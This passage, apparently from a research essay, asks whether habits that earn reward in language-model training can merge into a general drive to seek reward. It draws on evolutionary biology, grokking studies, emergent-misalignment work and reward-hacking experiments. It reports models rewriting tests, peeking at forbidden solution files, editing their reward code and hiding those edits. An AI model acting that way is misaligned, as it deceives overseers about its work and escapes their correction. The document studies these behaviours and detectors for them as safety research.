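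$$W = a + \sum_i r_i\,b_i$$

Here a is the number of offspring the individual has without help from relatives, b_i is the number of extra offspring that relative i has because of the individual's behavior, and r_i is how closely the two are related (1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins). Selection favors helping a relative when rb is greater than the number of offspring the helper gives up. If a woman has one fewer child but her help lets her sister raise three more, selection favors her helping because ½ × 3 is more than 1.

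Hardly anyone lives by this calculation. People get hungry, feel lust, love their children and care about status. Each of these drives tended to raise our ancestors' fitness, but none of them aims at fitness. This looks like evidence against the idea that habits correlated with reward can gradually combine into reward-seeking, but the strength of that evidence depends on why the drives stayed separate.

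### Drives that follow old cues

Tooby and Cosmides (1990) argued in *The Past Explains the Present* that biologists often confuse evolution's "goal" with the organism's. Selection keeps designs that reproduce well, which can look like the pursuit of a goal. But an organism "blindly executes the programs it inherits", and those programs fit past conditions. Tooby and Cosmides later called organisms adaptation-executers rather than fitness-maximizers. An *adaptation* is a feature that selection built because it solved a recurring problem.

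Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, took up the phrase in his 2007 essay *Adaptation-Executers, Not Fitness-Maximizers*. Fifty thousand years ago, a taste for sugar and fat led people to scarce calories. Calories are no longer scarce in rich countries, but our taste buds haven't changed, and a scoop of ice cream contains more sugar, fat and salt than anything our ancestors could find.

Tooby and Cosmides list other cases where modern life supplies the old cue without what it used to indicate:

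| Cue | What it used to indicate | Where the link fails |
|---|---|---|
| Sweetness | Nutritional value | Saccharin |
| The sight of a fertile partner | A chance to have children | Pornography |
| A feeling of elation | Success at something useful | Narcotics |
| Having grown up together | Being siblings | Israeli kibbutzim |

The last row concerns incest. Children who grow up together usually feel no sexual interest in each other later, which kept our ancestors from mating with siblings. In the kibbutzim, unrelated children who grew up together in small groups also avoided each other as partners.

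Contraception is perhaps the clearest case. Symons (1990) observed in *Adaptiveness and Adaptation* that most people in industrial societies choose to have far fewer children than they know they could. They know this because some similar couples have very large families. The Hutterites, a religious community in North America, averaged more than ten children per family, and Tooby and Cosmides noted that few outsiders showed interest in copying them.

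Even so, the separate drives have produced many descendants. Tooby and Cosmides attribute the human population's growth from about five million to five billion in ten thousand years mainly to better food production and public health. Drives can therefore produce a high total without aiming at it, as with the coding agent's bundle of habits.

### Could a general drive for fitness have evolved?

Symons thought it impossible. A mind with only the rule "maximize the number of offspring you raise" would be like a chess program with only the rule "win". Tooby and Cosmides supported this with an argument about cues:

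1. A decision rule has to start from something the organism can detect.
2. Fitness is a distant consequence of an action, so the organism can't detect it when it acts and must rely on cues.
3. A cue that predicts one outcome in one environment can predict a different outcome in another, as growing up together does in a kibbutz.
4. A rule meant for every possible environment therefore couldn't rely on any cue, and its choices would be random.

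The biologist Richard Alexander and the anthropologist Paul Turke held that human consciousness is fairly close to a general fitness-maximizer, because people can imagine possible futures and compare them. Tooby and Cosmides agreed that people plan but replied that a planner needs goals it can recognize. Evolution supplied intermediate goals, such as a good diet or sexual satisfaction.

The argument about cues succeeds against a drive that would work in every conceivable environment, but it is much weaker against a broad drive that works in many environments and can draw on a lot of knowledge. A chess program can't consist only of the rule "win", but it can combine that aim with knowledge of how to play. A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay made the related point that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, executes instructions and can also be described as maximizing the value of its position.

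Tooby and Cosmides describe rules that identify something by its relation to the individual. No fixed image of a mother would work for every infant, so the rule has to be more like "the woman who nursed me and took care of me". A rule such as "whatever my work will be compared with" could identify a grader in the same way, whether it was a test suite, a rubric or a human rater. The rule would still need reliable cues, but a language model already learns a good deal in pretraining about what tests and rubrics look like.

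### Turner's counterexample and Christiano's reply

Turner used evolution to argue that developers who select models for high reward need not get models that pursue reward. Evolution selected for inclusive genetic fitness but did not produce organisms that pursue it. The common inference from "selected for X" to "pursues X" is therefore invalid in general, and anyone who expects it to hold for reward needs a further argument.

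He thinks the inference fails because selection favors whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object around, training favors reaching red objects as much as earning reward.

Christiano agreed that people don't effectively maximize inclusive genetic fitness. But he thought they have a fairly strong desire for fit grandchildren, and that this desire would become stronger under further selection.

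A calculation with invented numbers shows how that could happen. Suppose 10% of people strongly want children and have three each, everyone else has two, and children always inherit their parents' attitude. The odds that a person strongly wants children then rise by half every generation, so the share of people who do reaches 46% after five generations and 86% after ten. Real attitudes pass from parent to child much less reliably, so any actual change would be slower.

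Turner's single counterexample is enough to refute the general rule that selection for a target produces pursuit of that target. It doesn't establish how often selection has that result, and he didn't claim that it did.

Christiano's reply shows that selection can produce a drive fairly close to its target, but not the target itself. A man who wanted only to spread his genes would be very eager to donate sperm, and few men are. The desire for children that spreads in the calculation is also only a proxy for fitness, though a better one than lust once contraception exists. Further selection would bring people closer to pursuing fitness only if, in their circumstances, the remaining difference kept reducing their fitness.

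Contraception is also limited evidence because reliable methods have been common for only a few generations. We are seeing how old drives behave in a new environment before selection has had much time to change them. The closest parallel is a model that has finished training and meets an unfamiliar task. During training, each new kind of task also changes the model's weights, so Christiano's argument about further selection is stronger.

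### Which explanations hold for a language model?

Our ancestors had no concept of genetic fitness, so they couldn't aim for it. This explanation for separate drives doesn't apply to language models, which learn about rewards and graders in pretraining. But people have now had the concept of fitness for decades and few have adopted it as a goal, so understanding a target evidently isn't enough to make someone want it.

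Slow feedback may be another reason. Selection acts on the number of descendants left after a lifetime of choices, which is very weak evidence about any one choice. By contrast, a coding agent may receive a score within minutes or hours, and the training algorithm can compare several attempts at the same problem. The difficulty partly returns on long tasks, where one score may cover thousands of decisions.

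Another reason is that brains learn within a lifetime from inborn signals supplied by genes, such as sweetness and pain, rather than from fitness itself. If a thought leads someone to have more children, selection can't strengthen that thought directly. It can only favor genes that make similar thoughts more likely in later generations, and whatever the person learned dies with them unless others learn it too. This explanation largely doesn't apply to language models, because reward changes the same weights that produced the thought, and the changed weights carry over to the next round of training.

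The brain's reward system may therefore be a better comparison for reinforcement learning than fitness is. The evidence on whether people seek reward itself is mixed. Symons cites a report that some Efe, hunter-gatherers of the Ituri Forest in central Africa, would walk four and a half hours to a village, work for two hours and walk back for enough tobacco and cannabis to last twelve hours. Turner guessed that most people, unless they were very hungry, would choose the pleasure of pizza without the pizza over the pizza without the pleasure. But he thought reward was usually a weaker, secondary motive, and he said he didn't know how pleasure relates to the brain's learning signal.

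Fitness is also a less definite target than reward. Tooby and Cosmides point out that different sets of genes in one body can spread in different ways, so no single behavior is best for all of them. For example, genes that pass only through mothers gain nothing from sons. A training process, by contrast, computes a definite reward for each response. Different graders reward different things, but "whatever the grader rewards" describes all of them.

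The explanation that applies best to AI agents is that the separate drives were good enough. Before saccharin and contraception, someone who calculated fitness would mostly have made the same choices as someone who followed hunger and lust, but more slowly and with more mistakes. Similarly, a coding agent has little to gain from calculating reward as long as its habits earn nearly all the reward available.

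Human evolution is therefore a reasonable precedent for a model trained on a narrow set of reliable graders, but weak evidence about a model that is trained on many different graders and can learn to predict them.

### One scale for different goods

When people choose between their drives, those drives may be less separate than they seem. Someone deciding between a meal and an evening with friends has to compare the two, and many neuroscientists think the brain does this by valuing different goods on a single scale, or *common currency*. Dino Levy and Paul Glimcher reviewed the case for this view in 2012.

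Chib, Rangel and colleagues (2009) scanned people's brains as they made real purchasing decisions about food, other consumer goods and monetary gambles. Activity in one part of the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the front of the brain, rose and fell with how much people valued the items in each category. Grabenhorst and Rolls, in *Value, pleasure and choice in the ventral prefrontal cortex*, conclude from a wider range of evidence that this area and the neighboring orbitofrontal cortex compute the value of different stimuli on a common scale. Other circuits in the ventromedial area then turn those values into a choice.

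If this is right, hunger and the desire for company share a mechanism for making choices but still have different goals. The common scale measures how much a person wants each option, which need not match the option's effect on fitness.

The evidence for the scale is open to dispute. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, point out that brain activity that tracks value could instead reflect attention, a planned movement or how vigorously someone is about to act. They also argue that people can choose without calculating values. One way to do so is the *priority heuristic*, in which a person compares the options on one feature and moves on to the next only if the first doesn't settle the matter. Rules like this can lead someone to prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, which is impossible if each option has a fixed value on one scale.

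Hayden and Niv accept that the brain can calculate values when it needs to, but doubt that it normally does. They suggest that it often learns directly which actions to take. Policy-gradient training can also work this way, so a language model needn't develop a common scale of value just because its training uses a numerical reward.

If a coding agent did develop one, it would be something between a bundle of heuristics and a reward-seeker. Suppose it chooses the action a with the highest value of

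$$V(a) = w_1\,T(a) + w_2\,S(a) + w_3\,M(a)$$

where T is the number of tests it expects to pass, S is how polished its summary will be, M is the size of a displayed metric, and the weights w are fixed by past training. The agent can trade these things off against one another, but V contains no term for what the current grader rewards.

Suppose the agent has time either to polish its summary, which raises S by 1, or to work on a failing test, which raises T by 0.8 on average. Neither choice affects the metric, and w₁ and w₂ both equal 1, so the agent polishes the summary. A reward-seeker that expected the grader to weigh tests and summaries equally would do the same. If both then learn that this grader ignores summaries, the reward-seeker works on the test, while the agent with the common scale still polishes the summary.

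Finding one internal signal that predicts the agent's choices across many tasks would not be enough to show that the agent seeks reward. The signal might only combine several separate aims or, as Hayden and Niv's objection suggests, reflect something else that accompanies choice.

A common scale could still make reward-seeking easier to build. Once several aims feed into one value, training could influence many kinds of choice at once by adding a term for what the grader rewards. This is speculative, and evidence from primates suggests that adding such a term is far from automatic. Grabenhorst and Rolls describe a common scale in humans and other primates, yet no term for genetic fitness seems to have been added to it.

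## Do separate circuits in a network merge as training continues?

Researchers can save a copy of a neural network at any point in training and examine its parts, which they can't do with a brain at each stage of its evolution. This makes it easier to study whether separate drives merge. Researchers look for *circuits*, groups of internal components that together do one job. *Consolidation* happens when one shared circuit replaces several separate ones and does all their jobs. If the coding agent's habits for tests, raters and metrics consolidated, the agent would have a single mechanism for finding out what the grader checks.

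### From memorized answers to a rule

The best-understood case of consolidation is in arithmetic. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The network soon answered all of these correctly but still failed on the rest. After about 10,000 passes through the data, it began to get nearly all the others right. Researchers call this delayed improvement *grokking*.

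The finished network treats numbers as angles. It places a and b on a circle, adds their angles, and gives each possible answer c a score of roughly

$$\text{score}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k}{113}\,(a+b-c)\right)$$

where the α's are constants. Every cosine peaks at the right answer. A single cosine would score some wrong answers almost as highly, but the network adds up five with different frequencies k, which all peak together only at the right one.

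Once they knew the rule, Nanda and colleagues could trace its growth in earlier copies of the network. They deleted the five frequencies from the output to see how much the network depended on them, and separately deleted everything else to see how well the rule worked alone. They found three phases:

| Phase | Passes through the data | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | The network learned the training answers without using the five frequencies |
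| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | It relied on the frequencies more and more, while its accuracy stayed the same |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorized answers faded and accuracy on new pairs jumped |

So most of the rule had formed before anyone testing the network could have noticed it. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) reports the same three phases for a wider class of mathematical operations. But the delay varies a lot. In *ExPLAIND* (2025), a network learning the same kind of addition had nearly perfect training accuracy by about step 800 and perfect accuracy on new pairs by step 1,939.

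The general circuit grew alongside the memorized answers and then replaced them, so "merging" is not quite the right word. Nothing in the analysis suggests that the circuit was built from those answers. A general concern with graders might also grow unseen while a coding agent's habits still produce its behavior, but it would then replace those habits rather than be built from them. Also, the network learned from correct answers, which give far more direct guidance than a score does.

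Such a circuit would be hard to catch early. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of networks, points out that researchers typically work out the completed mechanism first and then look for it in earlier checkpoints. To watch reward-seeking form this way, they would first need a model that already seeks reward and a good account of how it does so.

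### Why the cheaper circuit wins

The networks studied by Nanda and colleagues didn't grok without *weight decay* or some similar pressure. Weight decay shrinks every weight slightly at each step, which amounts to adding a penalty to the quantity that training minimizes:

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \frac{\alpha}{2}\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

Here L_task measures the network's errors, ‖θ‖² is the sum of the squared weights and α sets the strength of the penalty.

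Varma, Shah and colleagues (2023), in *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency*, used this penalty to explain why the rule prevails over memorization. They call a circuit efficient if it produces a large output score from small weights. Even when every training answer is right, the network can lower L_task further by becoming more confident, so training keeps strengthening the circuits that give the right answers. Weight decay shrinks the weights of all these circuits, and the more efficient circuit ends up stronger. Memorization needs larger weights for every extra example but the rule doesn't, so the rule is more efficient above some *critical dataset size*.

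This account led to two untested predictions. The first was that a network that has learned the rule should go back to memorizing if it continues training on a dataset well below the critical size. Varma and colleagues observed this "ungrokking", and the dataset size at which it happened didn't depend on the strength of the weight decay. The second was that a network trained on a dataset near the critical size might end up with a mixture of both circuits. At least six of 200 training runs near that size clearly did, including one that reached 83% accuracy on new pairs.

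The earlier toy calculation, in which each environment has a local weight and all share one more, shows what the same pressure could do to habits. Suppose an agent has learned nine habits one at a time. Each has raised the log-odds of grader-directed behavior by 8 through its own local weight, and the shared weight is still zero. The squared weights add up to 9 × 64 = 576. For N environments and a shared feature with activity a, the smallest total that produces the same behavior in training is

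$$\frac{64\,N}{1+N a^2}$$

If the feature is fully active (a = 1), this comes to 57.6, with local weights of 0.8 and a shared weight of 7.2. Weight decay would gradually move the agent toward these weights. Its behavior in the nine training environments would stay the same, but its rate of grader-directed behavior in an unseen environment would rise from 2% to 96%. If the feature is only a tenth as active, the best arrangement saves 8%, and that rate rises only to about 3%.

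Reinforcement learning may give this process little opportunity. Once every attempt at a problem earns full reward, the update does nothing until weight decay has weakened the habits enough to lower the reward. Training runs can also be short. Wu and Tang's models learned to rewrite their tests within a run of 200 steps, whereas the addition network needed thousands of passes over the same few thousand sums.

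Varma and colleagues acknowledge that grokking sometimes happens without weight decay, so some other pressure must also favor the rule. They also say their explanation assumes that there are no circuits between memorization and the full rule. For graders, intermediate circuits are easy to imagine. A circuit that finds the tests wherever they are would lie between one that opens a particular file and one that works out what any grader rewards. If habits do consolidate, they would probably do so partially and in several steps rather than in one late jump.

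Ungrokking suggests that consolidation could also be reversible. A model that acquired a general drive from many graders might revert to separate habits if it then trained for a long time on only two or three. Nobody seems to have tested this.

### Partial strategies in mice and networks

Animals also learn some tasks in steps. Boyd-Meredith, Holobetz and Saxe (2025), in *Stage-like Emergence of Task Strategies in Animals and in Neural Networks*, trained mice to run along a virtual corridor with two marked zones. On each trial, licking a spout paid off in only one of the zones, and a pattern on the wall near the start showed which. The mice went through four strategies:

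1. They licked everywhere.
2. They licked in both zones.
3. They licked in the near zone, and in the far zone only if the near one hadn't paid.
4. They followed the pattern on the wall.

A small network went through the same four stages. It licked with a learned probability, and training favored reward minus a penalty for each lick. Nothing in the network represented a strategy or a hypothesis. The stages corresponded to *saddle points*, where the gradient almost vanishes and learning slows down until training moves the weights in a direction that improves the score. The simplest example is a network that multiplies its input by two weights in turn. When both weights are close to zero, they change slowly because the gradient for each is proportional to the other, as with the shared feature and its weight in the earlier toy calculation.

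This is some of the better evidence for gradual assembly, since each partial strategy wasted fewer licks than the one before and the full strategy came last. But the strategies became more selective rather than more general. The mice started with a crude rule that they applied everywhere, then learned when not to use it. A coding agent that followed the same course would start by trying to satisfy every checker and end up knowing precisely which ones affect its reward.

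Boyd-Meredith and colleagues also had to give the network inputs for the zones, the pattern on the wall and whether it had already received a reward, and the strategies it learned depended on these inputs. A pretrained language model probably already has the equivalent inputs for graders.

### Networks that keep their heuristics

Large language models don't seem to merge the separate circuits they use for ordinary arithmetic. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined four models released between 2021 and 2024 as they completed prompts such as "226 − 68 =". They swapped the activity of individual neurons between prompts to see which ones affected the answer. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to account for most of each model's performance.

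Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One neuron raised the probability of every answer between 150 and 180 when the result of a subtraction fell in that range. Others responded to features such as whether the first number was even. In Llama3-8B, the researchers could match 91% of the most important neurons to such a rule. No single rule gives the answer, but each favors a range or type of number, and many of them overlap at the right one. Nikankin and colleagues call this a "bag of heuristics". When they switched off all the neurons for one heuristic, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points.

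The researchers also followed one model, Pythia-6.9B, from step 23,000 of its training to step 143,000. At every checkpoint, removing 25 well-chosen heuristic neurons per layer brought accuracy close to zero, so the model had no other method to fall back on. Training refined the heuristics without replacing them, since those present at the end already accounted for 79% of the heuristics' effect, on average, at each earlier checkpoint.

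The small network may have found a rule when these much larger ones didn't because Nanda and colleagues trained it repeatedly on nothing but addition. In a language model's training text, sums are scattered among everything else, so there is less to gain from a perfect method for them. The way the models read numbers may also matter. Llama3-8B reads any number up to 1,000 as a single token, and Nikankin and colleagues note that the methods people use depend on separating the digits. The models also had to answer immediately, so the finding doesn't apply when newer models write out their working.

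Nikankin and colleagues cite a finding that a model trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello also uses many heuristics. They remark that heuristics are sufficient for that task. Heuristics may also be sufficient for a coding agent that is scored by only a few kinds of grader.

Longer training doesn't always favor the more general method either. In *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer network to label a handwritten character after seeing two labeled examples, one of which always matched it. The network could copy the matching example's label, which also works for labels it has never seen. Or it could remember the character's usual label from training and choose it from the two shown.

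The network first used the more flexible of two strategies, which was copying. Copying then coexisted with a memory-based strategy between about 3 million and 20 million training sequences, until the memory-based one took over. Both relied on the same second layer, and the switch came almost entirely from changes in the first layer. When the researchers put the final second layer into earlier copies of the network, their behavior hardly changed. The copying strategy also couldn't develop quickly unless the memory-based one was slowly developing too. When the researchers made the third character identical to its match, copying no longer disappeared.

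So two strategies can share a circuit, help each other develop and still compete. If researchers found that a coding agent used one component both to read tests and to please raters, that wouldn't show the two habits served the same aim. Varma and colleagues mention related work in which weight decay kept the flexible strategy strong, so efficiency may again affect which strategy lasts.

*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) proposes that ordinary training tends to keep circuits from merging. On this hypothesis, networks develop *fractured* representations, in which several redundant pieces do what one could do. These pieces also become *entangled* with unrelated ones, so behaviors that should be independent affect each other. If this is right, an exploit could spread from one task to another because their circuits are entangled, without any general drive to seek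 reward.

### Harmful habits that share a circuit from the start

For misbehavior, the closest evidence comes from *emergent misalignment*, in which developers fine-tune a model (train it further) on a small dataset of harmful examples of one narrow kind, and it begins to misbehave on unrelated questions. These models learn by imitating examples, not from reward.

*Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, a research update, compares general misalignment with misalignment limited to one topic. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad answers to about 60% of medical questions and about 40% of general ones. To confine the problem to medicine, the researchers added a penalty for changing the model's behavior on other topics. The resulting model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions.

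The general version nevertheless fitted the medical training data better with smaller changes to the weights, and it held up better when the researchers added random noise. When they removed the penalty and continued training, the narrow model became generally misaligned. A model trained with a weak penalty could appear misaligned only on medical questions, but scaling up its learned weight changes brought out the general misalignment. These results are close to what Varma and colleagues' account would predict if "give harmful answers" is more efficient than "give harmful answers when the question is medical".

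It is less clear why the condition should be a disadvantage. One of the researchers suggested that a model's internal check for medical questions sometimes fails, and that each failure raises the loss when the training target is a bad answer. A commenter doubted this because models are surely good at recognizing medical questions. Another thought that a change of personality is easier to learn than a conditional rule.

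The 2026 conference paper *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* reports that models fine-tuned on different harmful datasets arrive at the same direction, or pattern of internal activity, for general misalignment. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues also found similar directions across separately trained models.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, also looked for shared components. They fine-tuned three copies of a three-billion-weight Qwen model, one each on harmful medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice. They ranked 368 attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, by how much each contributed to the misaligned direction. Three heads appeared in the top five for all three models. Three random sets of five would have even one head in common in fewer than one in a thousand tries.

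Putting the original model's activity back into each model's top five heads reduced misaligned answers:

| Fine-tuned on | Before | Top five heads restored | Random heads restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The shared heads were also partly interchangeable. Haseeb and Tahir moved the activity of these three heads from one model to another, which restored between 59% and 119% of their original effect. These tests used only nine prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain.

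This apparent consolidation seems to reflect sharing that began before fine-tuning. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had a larger Qwen model read identical text before any harmful fine-tuning, while a prompt described the speaker as either reckless or careful, and recorded the difference in the model's internal activity. The differences for four unrelated subjects, including code, overlapped 657 times as much as random directions would. Blocking these directions throughout fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% of answers to zero, and adding them to the model without fine-tuning produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

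Each narrow lesson appears to have drawn on something these models had in common from the start, so separate harmful habits don't seem to have formed first and joined later. Nadaf also found that the same amount of bad data caused more broad misalignment when it was spread over four subjects, which fits the idea that variety strengthens whatever the tasks share. However, the evidence comes from a single model. Blocking the directions also stopped it from learning the narrow bad behavior, so they may be necessary for bad advice of any kind, not just for its spread.

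### Internal directions for reward hacking

If exploits share a mechanism, a direction found using one exploit should detect or suppress others. Wu and Tang's shortcut direction, built from everyday sentences, scored 97 at detecting test tampering, on a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect. Directions for wordiness, formality and coding style scored between 51 and 57. When the researchers reduced the reward for attempts that scored high on the shortcut direction, tampering fell from 99.9% to 24.9% in one model and from 78.9% to 15.1% in the other.

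The "shortcut" direction may represent something broader than taking shortcuts. In one of the published sentence pairs, both speakers mention a metric that rewards closing customer-support tickets. One plans to maximize the score by closing tickets without fixing anything, while the other plans to fix the underlying problem. In another pair, both speakers know that an evaluator looks for certain keywords. Since both sentences in a pair mention the metric or evaluator, they differ mainly in whether the speaker aims at the score or at its purpose. The evaluation-awareness pairs, by contrast, are mostly about being watched or tested. Wu and Tang's result is therefore more compatible with a general aim of scoring well than the name "shortcut" implies, although they tested only one kind of exploit.

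Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, identified directions in a Qwen model's activity as it attempted programming problems with deliberately corrupted tests, which a correct program can't pass. Without intervention, the model hacked 27% of these problems. Limiting its activity along a hacking direction reduced this to 3% or less without much loss of programming ability. The same directions also reduced hacking on written tasks from the School of Reward Hacks dataset, after the researchers adjusted the limits using 91 examples.

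The direction may represent trickery more than graders, though. The words most closely associated with it included "trick" and "disguise". When Meek and colleagues strengthened it while the model wrote short stories, the main characters lied more often. A story has no tests to pass, so it isn't obvious why a direction that represented only "what will earn a high score here" would make characters lie more.

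Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, used such a direction during reinforcement learning. Their model had to build sums that reached a target number, which was stored in a file it was told not to open. Ordinary training raised the rate of peeking from about 15% to 100% within ten updates. The researchers then subtracted an internal score for cheating from the reward. They derived one version of this score from examples of honest and hacked software tasks, not from this puzzle. Peeking nearly disappeared, whereas a random direction had no such effect.

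The change carried over to chess puzzles with a forbidden solution file. The original model peeked at the file in 30% of these puzzles. After ordinary training on the number puzzles, it peeked in 99%, and after training with the internal penalty, it peeked in no more than 0.4%. The chess result is weak evidence of a broad drive because the exploit was the same in both games. A direction from software hacks also suppressed peeking, which is more informative.

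Some of these directions exist before the training that increases hacking. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (2026) prepared a monitor on a base model and used it to steer an updated version. Detected hacking on 64 programming problems fell to zero, while the number of problems solved rose from 12 to 14. Steering the other way increased hacking. As with harmful advice, the later training seems to have made more use of directions that were already present.

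The most direct way to look for a common cause is to train away one exploit and measure the rest. Beigi and colleagues came closest to this when they trained their countermeasure on a single exploit:

| Countermeasure trained on | Exploit measured | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | Padded answers | 347 to 178 tokens |
| Padded answers | Sycophancy | 72.4% to 42.1% |
| Sycophancy | Gaming of code tests | 61.3% to 48.2% |

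Sycophancy and padding clearly have something in common. Gaming code tests fell by only about a fifth, so most of that behavior must depend on something else. Even the overlap between sycophancy and padding is open to interpretation, because a countermeasure trained on sycophancy may also respond directly to padding. Fixing only the flaw that rewarded one exploit would be a cleaner test.

### Do exploits have a rule in common?

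Separate circuits seem most likely to consolidate when one rule covers all the cases, training penalizes keeping them separate, and training lasts long enough for the less penalized circuit to take over. Modular addition meets all these conditions. The rule gives the complete answer to every sum, so the network can drop what it memorized without losing accuracy.

The rule "find out what determines the score and supply it" covers reading tests, flattering raters and raising a displayed metric, but it leaves out how to do each of these. At most, the exploits could share a circuit for deciding to look for the scoring method and act on it. The skills for satisfying each grader would remain separate, so an agent with a general drive to seek reward could still look like a bag of heuristics to anyone who examined its neurons one by one.

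The agent could also learn a simpler rule. If exploits earn reward in nearly every environment, "cheat whenever possible" works just as well and doesn't require the agent to predict the grader. The research on harmful advice suggests that a pretrained model can learn a broad trait of this kind more easily than a conditional one. But if some environments penalize cheating, the agent has to learn exceptions, and each one makes the rule more complex. With hundreds of graders, tracking what the current one rewards could become the simplest rule that works.

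## Does attending to the grader help a model find new exploits?

Tracking the current grader could become self-reinforcing. In the spreadsheet example, the update favored attempts in which the agent worked out what the grader would check. An agent that does this more often may also get better at it, for instance by learning to spot gaps in scoring scripts, and so earn more reward each time.

Nishimura-Gasparian, Dunn and colleagues (2024) proposed part of this loop in *Reward hacking behavior can generalize across tasks*. They suggested that training on several tasks with exploits favors reasoning that works on all of them, and that this reasoning then helps the model hack new tasks.

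### A model of the loop

A small model, invented here as an illustration, gives the conditions under which the loop would take off. Let a be the share of attempts in which the agent attends to the grader:

$$\frac{da}{dt} = a(1-a)\,(q + h\,a - c)$$

Here t is training time, and q is the extra reward that attending brings by chance, before the agent has practiced. Practice can add as much as h more. The term c is what the agent loses by attending, including effort it could have spent on the task itself. The factor a(1 − a) is there because training can compare attending with not attending only if the agent sometimes does each. The equations in *Physics of RL* would square this factor, which slows changes near 0% and 100% but gives the same threshold.

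Attention grows when the bracket is positive, so the threshold is

$$a^* = \frac{c - q}{h}$$

With q = 0, h = 0.5 and c = 0.05, the threshold is 10%. If attention starts at 8%, it falls to 1% after about 75 units of time. If it starts at 12%, it reaches 50% after about 39 units and 90% about 7 units later. If q is greater than c, there is no threshold, and attention grows from any starting share above zero.

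So the loop can make reward-seeking build up faster, but it doesn't explain how the process starts. Unless chance rewards outweigh the disadvantages of attending to the grader, something else has to get the agent past the threshold. Pretraining or examples of cheating in the training data might do this.

A run of easy tasks could do it too. If these tasks raised q to 0.1, an agent that starts at 1% would pass 10% after about 35 units of time. The developers could then remove the easy tasks, and attention would keep growing.

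In the model, practice depends only on how often the agent currently attends to the grader. A real network would keep some of its skill even if it later attended less often, which would make the loop harder to reverse.

### Does attention come before the exploits?

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) compares sibling models on identical tasks and finds that those given reinforcement learning after pretraining hack substantially more often. The comparison can't show whether attention to the grader caused the difference. If it did, a model should learn to predict the grader before hacking becomes common.

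Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) tested this order directly in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*. They trained their main model, which has 14 billion weights, on programming problems and scored its solutions with an incomplete set of tests. The tests had three weaknesses, which the prompts didn't mention, so the model had to discover the exploits itself. At successive checkpoints, the researchers showed the model finished programs and asked whether each one solved the problem, whether the tests would accept it, and what could let it pass without solving the problem.

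The model's scores on the three questions rose in that order, and all three rose before hacking became frequent. Checkpoints with high scores but little hacking tended to be followed by heavy hacking. The model's pass rate on a complete set of tests peaked at 49% near step 100 and then fell to 12%, while its hacking rate approached 65%.

When the researchers blocked some exploits, the model moved to the ones that still worked. An agent that attends to the grader would do this, but training updates alone could also produce the switch by strengthening whichever exploit still earned reward. Better causal evidence comes from removing the model's internal directions for the three abilities, which reduced hacking and left most of its programming ability intact.

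However, in one series of responses to a sorting problem, the exploit came before any reasoning about the grader. At step 20, the model sorted the list honestly. At step 40, it used a trick that made the comparison succeed and seemed to treat this as a correct solution. At step 80, it expressed doubts. Only at step 140 did it write that the trick didn't solve the problem but that the tests would accept it. This is only one example, but it illustrates how a habit could precede an understanding of the grader, much as gradual assembly predicts.

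Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues also found that, after training, a model thought more often about how someone would evaluate its answer. It did this thinking in a private scratchpad before answering. They had GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, write five answers to each prompt and fine-tuned it on the highest-scoring one. They repeated this 15 times on four kinds of task with faulty scoring, including some that rewarded agreeing with the user's opinions. On four other kinds of task, the rate of hacking rose 2.6-fold on average, with increases ranging from 1 percentage point on an email task to 19 on a task about choosing code.

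Every task was multiple choice and the exploit was one of the options, so the model only had to choose the exploit, not devise it. Hacking also spread without written thoughts about evaluation. In a separate experiment, models that imitated examples of hacking without a scratchpad hacked 25% of the time on tasks they hadn't practiced, compared with 35% for models with one. Even fine-tuning on honest answers raised hacking in most settings. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning of any kind may weaken a model's safeguards, so some of the spread may have nothing to do with graders.

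### From flattery to reward tampering

The best-known test of whether small exploits lead to larger ones is Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison et al., 2024). The researchers trained a model in stages. It first earned reward for flattery and for agreeing with users' political views, and later for altering a checklist so that unfinished work looked finished. In the last environment, used only for testing, the model could edit a copy of the code that computed its reward.

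After the full curriculum, the model edited its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, or about one in 730. In 7 of those 45, it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A model that hadn't been through the curriculum never edited its reward in 100,000 trials.

Turner's figure of 8 in about 33,000 is much closer to the 7 than to the 45, so it probably counts only the trials in which the model also hid its tampering. Tampering of any kind was five or six times as common but still very rare, so Turner's argument that the model almost never tampered holds for either count.

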